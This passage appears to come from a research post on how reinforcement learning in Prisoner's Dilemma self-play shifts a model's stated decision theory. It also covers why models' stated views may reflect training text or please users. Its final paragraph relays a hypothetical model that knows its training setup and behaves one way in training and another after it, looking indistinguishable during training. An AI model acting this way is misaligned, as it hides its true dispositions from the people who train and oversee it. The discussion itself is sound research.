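At each step, the model produced 16 answers to a prompt, and the researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 90% of the answers cooperate. In a large group, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors 1.8, so the algorithm reinforces defection. The overall average is 0.9, and it falls to 0 once every answer defects. Training converged after 70 steps, and the average reward fell along the way, as one would expect from Bell and colleagues' theorem.

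Training also changed the model's opinions. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before training.

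The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how strong the effect is in commercial training. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on games that match the Prisoner's Dilemma so directly. A company might also reward a team of copies of one model for their combined result, which would reinforce cooperation.

### Why stated answers and trained behaviour may differ

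A model's answer to a question about Newcomb's problem may come mostly from its training text. One reader noticed, in the discussion of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. A model may also give the answer it expects the user to want. A commenter on the Kimi experiment pointed out that people who bring up FDT usually like it. In that experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 attempts, but this alone is weak evidence of what they would do for a reward.

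The Kimi results suggest that training on choices only partly changes opinions. Even after training converged, a net of only about 32% of the answers that had agreed with EDT alone had switched to CDT. On one question that mentioned that most LessWrong users favour one-boxing, the share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, so most answers still favoured EDT.

Trained behaviour may not carry over to new situations. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog imagined a model that follows functional decision theory and knows how its training works. In training, its actions give it no evidence about the environment, so it takes whichever action earns the most reward in the episode. After training, it may judge that its actions are evidence about what others predicted, and one-box. During training, it would look the same as an agent that had simply learned to two-box.
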